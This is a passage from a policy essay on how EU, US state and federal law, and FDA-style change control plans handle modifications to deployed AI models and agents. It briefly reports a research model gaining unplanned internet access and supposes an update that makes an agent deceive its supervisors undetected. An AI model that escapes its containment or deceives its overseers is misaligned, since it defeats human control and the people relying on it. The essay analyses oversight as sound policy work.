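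Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June, so the July incident doesn't show that a model can do harm before any release. A closer example is the OpenAI research model that gained limited internet access, after which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

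A filing due at deployment would not have warned a regulator about that research model. The Commission might have learned from the EU's early notice that a powerful model was in training, but not what the model was connected to. Incident reports help only after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would require one within 72 hours if a developer lost control of a frontier model, even if the model had done no damage.

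Regulators need test results to decide whether to clear a system, so requiring clearance before testing would be circular. A rule about how to run dangerous tests would make more sense. It could require developers to prove that a test network is cut off from the internet before they remove a model's safeguards against hacking, and to have someone watching who can stop the test. The rule should apply to government testers too, given what happened in July. A model may behave differently when it can't reach real websites, but testers can build realistic copies of most of what they need.

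### Europe's one-third rule

A law that covers changes after release has to define how much change matters. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the answer depends on who makes the change.

If the original developer changes the model, it legally remains the same model from the start of its main training run to the end of its use, so the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission again. The developer must still keep its documentation current and keep assessing the model's risks, including before important decisions such as a major update. Signatories of the Code of Practice must also update their model report if a material change, such as access to additional tools, undermines their case that the risk is acceptable.

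A company that changes another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says this test never applies to the original developer. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 10^26. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is one-third of a legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

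Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale. The chip used in *PostTrainBench* performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so in ten hours it can perform at most:

10^15 × 36,000 = 3.6 × 10^19 operations

Even the lower of the two fallback limits is about 900 times as high. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test today and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says the high limit is meant to let most companies build on existing models without extra burdens. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

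The Commission is right not to want a filing from every company that adapts a model to its own documents. A threshold set as a fraction of the original compute is also fairer than a fixed one, because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But compute is a poor measure of the changes that matter most here. Fine-tuning a published model to ignore its safeguards takes far less than one-third of the compute used to train it, and connecting it to a new tool takes none.

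The guidelines treat the fraction as only an indication of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could make more use of that underlying test, for example by presuming that a company has made a significant change if it removes the safeguards from a model with systemic risk and then offers the model to others.

### Substantial modification in American law

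California and New York describe which changes count instead of setting a number. California requires a new public report when a developer deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law published by the New York State Senate uses almost the same words. This wording can cover a small change with large effects, which the EU's fraction would miss. But it refers to a version of the model, so a developer could argue that new tools don't count if the weights are the same.

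New York also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). A model can therefore become a frontier model after release, but only through more training.

Regulators could settle some of this by writing further rules, which the Future of Privacy Forum notes New York's law allows. The state is also preparing to enforce the law. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

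The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a substantial modification in a way better suited to agents. The term means a significant change "in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way, and publishing its weights. Giving an agent a new tool would fit the first example.

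However, the definition gives developers a lot of discretion over what to report. A change needs a report only if it needs a risk assessment, and developers set out in their own safety frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. A developer that underestimates a new feature will see no reason to assess or report it. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to issue criteria within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Useful criteria would refer to something measurable, such as the agent's score on a standard hacking test with its new tools.

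The bill also covers unplanned changes. The licensed assessor of a very large developer must send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds because of new information, unexpected abilities or changes to the model. Suppose the assessor reaches that conclusion on March 1 and sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary on March 8. The developer has until March 15 to reply, the assessor until March 22 to give an opinion on the reply, and the developer until March 29 to send both to the Under Secretary. This is much faster than waiting for the next six-monthly report, but the agent can stay on sale throughout unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order.

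### Orders that follow the model

The FRONTIER Act extends each emergency order to modified and derived models, unless the order provides otherwise. If an order covered only the exact version it named, a developer could avoid it by changing the weights slightly.

A modified model is made by changing the weights of the model named in the order, whether by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another. A derived model is trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings. This definition includes distillation, which the bill's compute threshold largely misses. But the order covers derived models only if they were developed after the developer received it. If the developer had distilled a smaller model the week before, the Secretary would have to name that model separately.

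The Secretary can also tailor an order to particular uses, customers or safeguards. An order could let an agent keep writing reports but stop it from running programs, or suspend it only while a certain safeguard is off. In the Fable 5 case, this power would have allowed a far narrower response than cutting off every user.

The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A company that downloaded the weights earlier and has no connection to the developer can probably keep using them, even though its copy is the same model. Congress could extend the orders to everyone who offers the model to the public, but enforcing them against people who run it privately or abroad would be almost impossible.

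### The same agent under each law

Suppose a developer sells an agent that reads a small company's invoices and suggests which to pay. The underlying model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. In March the agent gets a web browser, the ability to run programs and access to the company's bank account. Nobody retrains the model. With its new tools, the agent completes 45% of the tasks in a standard hacking test, up from 20%. The new tools could come from the developer or from a customer that builds its own software around the model:

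| Legal test | The developer adds the tools | A customer adds the tools |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third guideline | No new notification, but the developer must reassess the risks | No new duties, because the customer used no training compute |
| California and New York | Unclear, because the weights haven't changed | No report |
| FRONTIER Act: substantial modification | Probably a new report, which the developer can publish the same day | Probably no report |
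| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | An existing order on the model still applies; a new one requires imminent catastrophic risk | An existing order binds the customer only if it knows of the order and acts together with the developer |

None of these laws would make anyone wait before switching on the new tools, even though the agent's score has more than doubled and it can now move money. If the customer adds the tools, probably nobody has to file anything.

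That may be the right result for one small company with one bank account. It is harder to defend if the customer is a software firm that sells the improved agent to 50,000 businesses. A law could make anyone who offers an agent to many other companies responsible for the tools they add to it. The number of businesses using the agent would be a reasonable threshold, because the software firm can count them.

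### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, faced a similar problem with medical software. A manufacturer normally has to file again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that improves its software by retraining it on new patient data could therefore have to file for every worthwhile update.

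In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without filing again. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

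Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software for new brands of scanner, provided that on a fixed set of test scans the new version finds at least 92% of strokes and raises a false alarm on no more than 10% of healthy patients. If a new version finds 94% of strokes and has a false alarm rate of 9%, the company can release it at once. If it finds 94% but has a false alarm rate of 12%, the company can't release it under the plan.

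If the company also wants the software to detect tumours, it needs a new filing, because planned changes have to stay within the device's intended use. Changing the plan generally requires a new filing too. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside its plan without filing breaks the law.

When the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, still only a small minority had an approved plan. Many of those devices are older than the law. Writing a plan also takes work before the manufacturer knows which changes it will want, so a manufacturer that updates its software only once every few years may prefer to file in the ordinary way. AI developers update their models far more often, so they would have a stronger reason to use plans.

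A plan for the invoice agent might let the developer add any tool from an approved list, or increase the computation used per answer, as long as the agent's score on the hacking test stays below 30%. The list might include the browser but not the bank account. In this example the score reached 45%, so the developer would have to file before releasing the new version, whichever tools it had added. Most updates would stay within such limits, so the regulator could spend its time on the few that didn't.

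The main weakness is that the developer has to foresee the change. A limit on test scores makes this easier, because the developer doesn't have to predict which update will make the agent better at hacking, but somebody still has to think of testing for hacking. If an update unexpectedly makes the agent good at deceiving the people who supervise it, and the plan contains no test for deception, the update will pass.

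A general-purpose model also has no single intended use that could set the limits of an approval. Stroke software that starts detecting tumours has clearly gone beyond its approval, but a model that answers questions about anything can become useful to a different kind of user without clearly exceeding any limit. Plans would therefore work better for agents that a developer sells for one purpose, such as paying invoices, than for the models they run on.

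Hospitals rarely rewrite the stroke software they buy, whereas companies buy AI models to build on them. A plan binds only the company that filed it, so it would not cover tools that customers add themselves.

### Which merger assumptions fail

Merger control is built around one event, the closing of the deal. Until then, the two businesses are separate and the regulator can still prevent the harm. Companies sometimes act early, as EP Energy's buyers did, but that breaks a rule everyone understands. An AI agent has no comparable date. OpenAI's research model reached the internet while still in development, and the invoice agent became riskier months after its release. A regulator also cannot simply forbid activity before release, because developers have to test a model to find out what it can do.

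The second assumption is that the parties who file know what they are filing about. A buyer and a seller can describe their whole deal, and an Australian chain can add up its own purchases. With an AI agent, that knowledge may be divided. The developer knows how it trained the model, but a software firm may have chosen the tools, and a customer decides what the agent may do without asking. In the UK incident, government testers had turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see some of this, so a law could require it to watch for dangerous uses and report them, but nobody can do that once people have downloaded the weights.

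Merger control also relies on what is reviewed staying the same afterward. A company that reports the purchase of 18 dialysis clinics will own those 18 clinics when the deal closes, and an official can look up what competes with each of them. But testing an agent with one attempt and no browser tells an evaluator little about what it would do with ten attempts and access to a bank account. Clearance for an agent would therefore have to specify the tools, permissions, safeguards and amount of computation it covers, and anyone who exceeded those limits would need new clearance.
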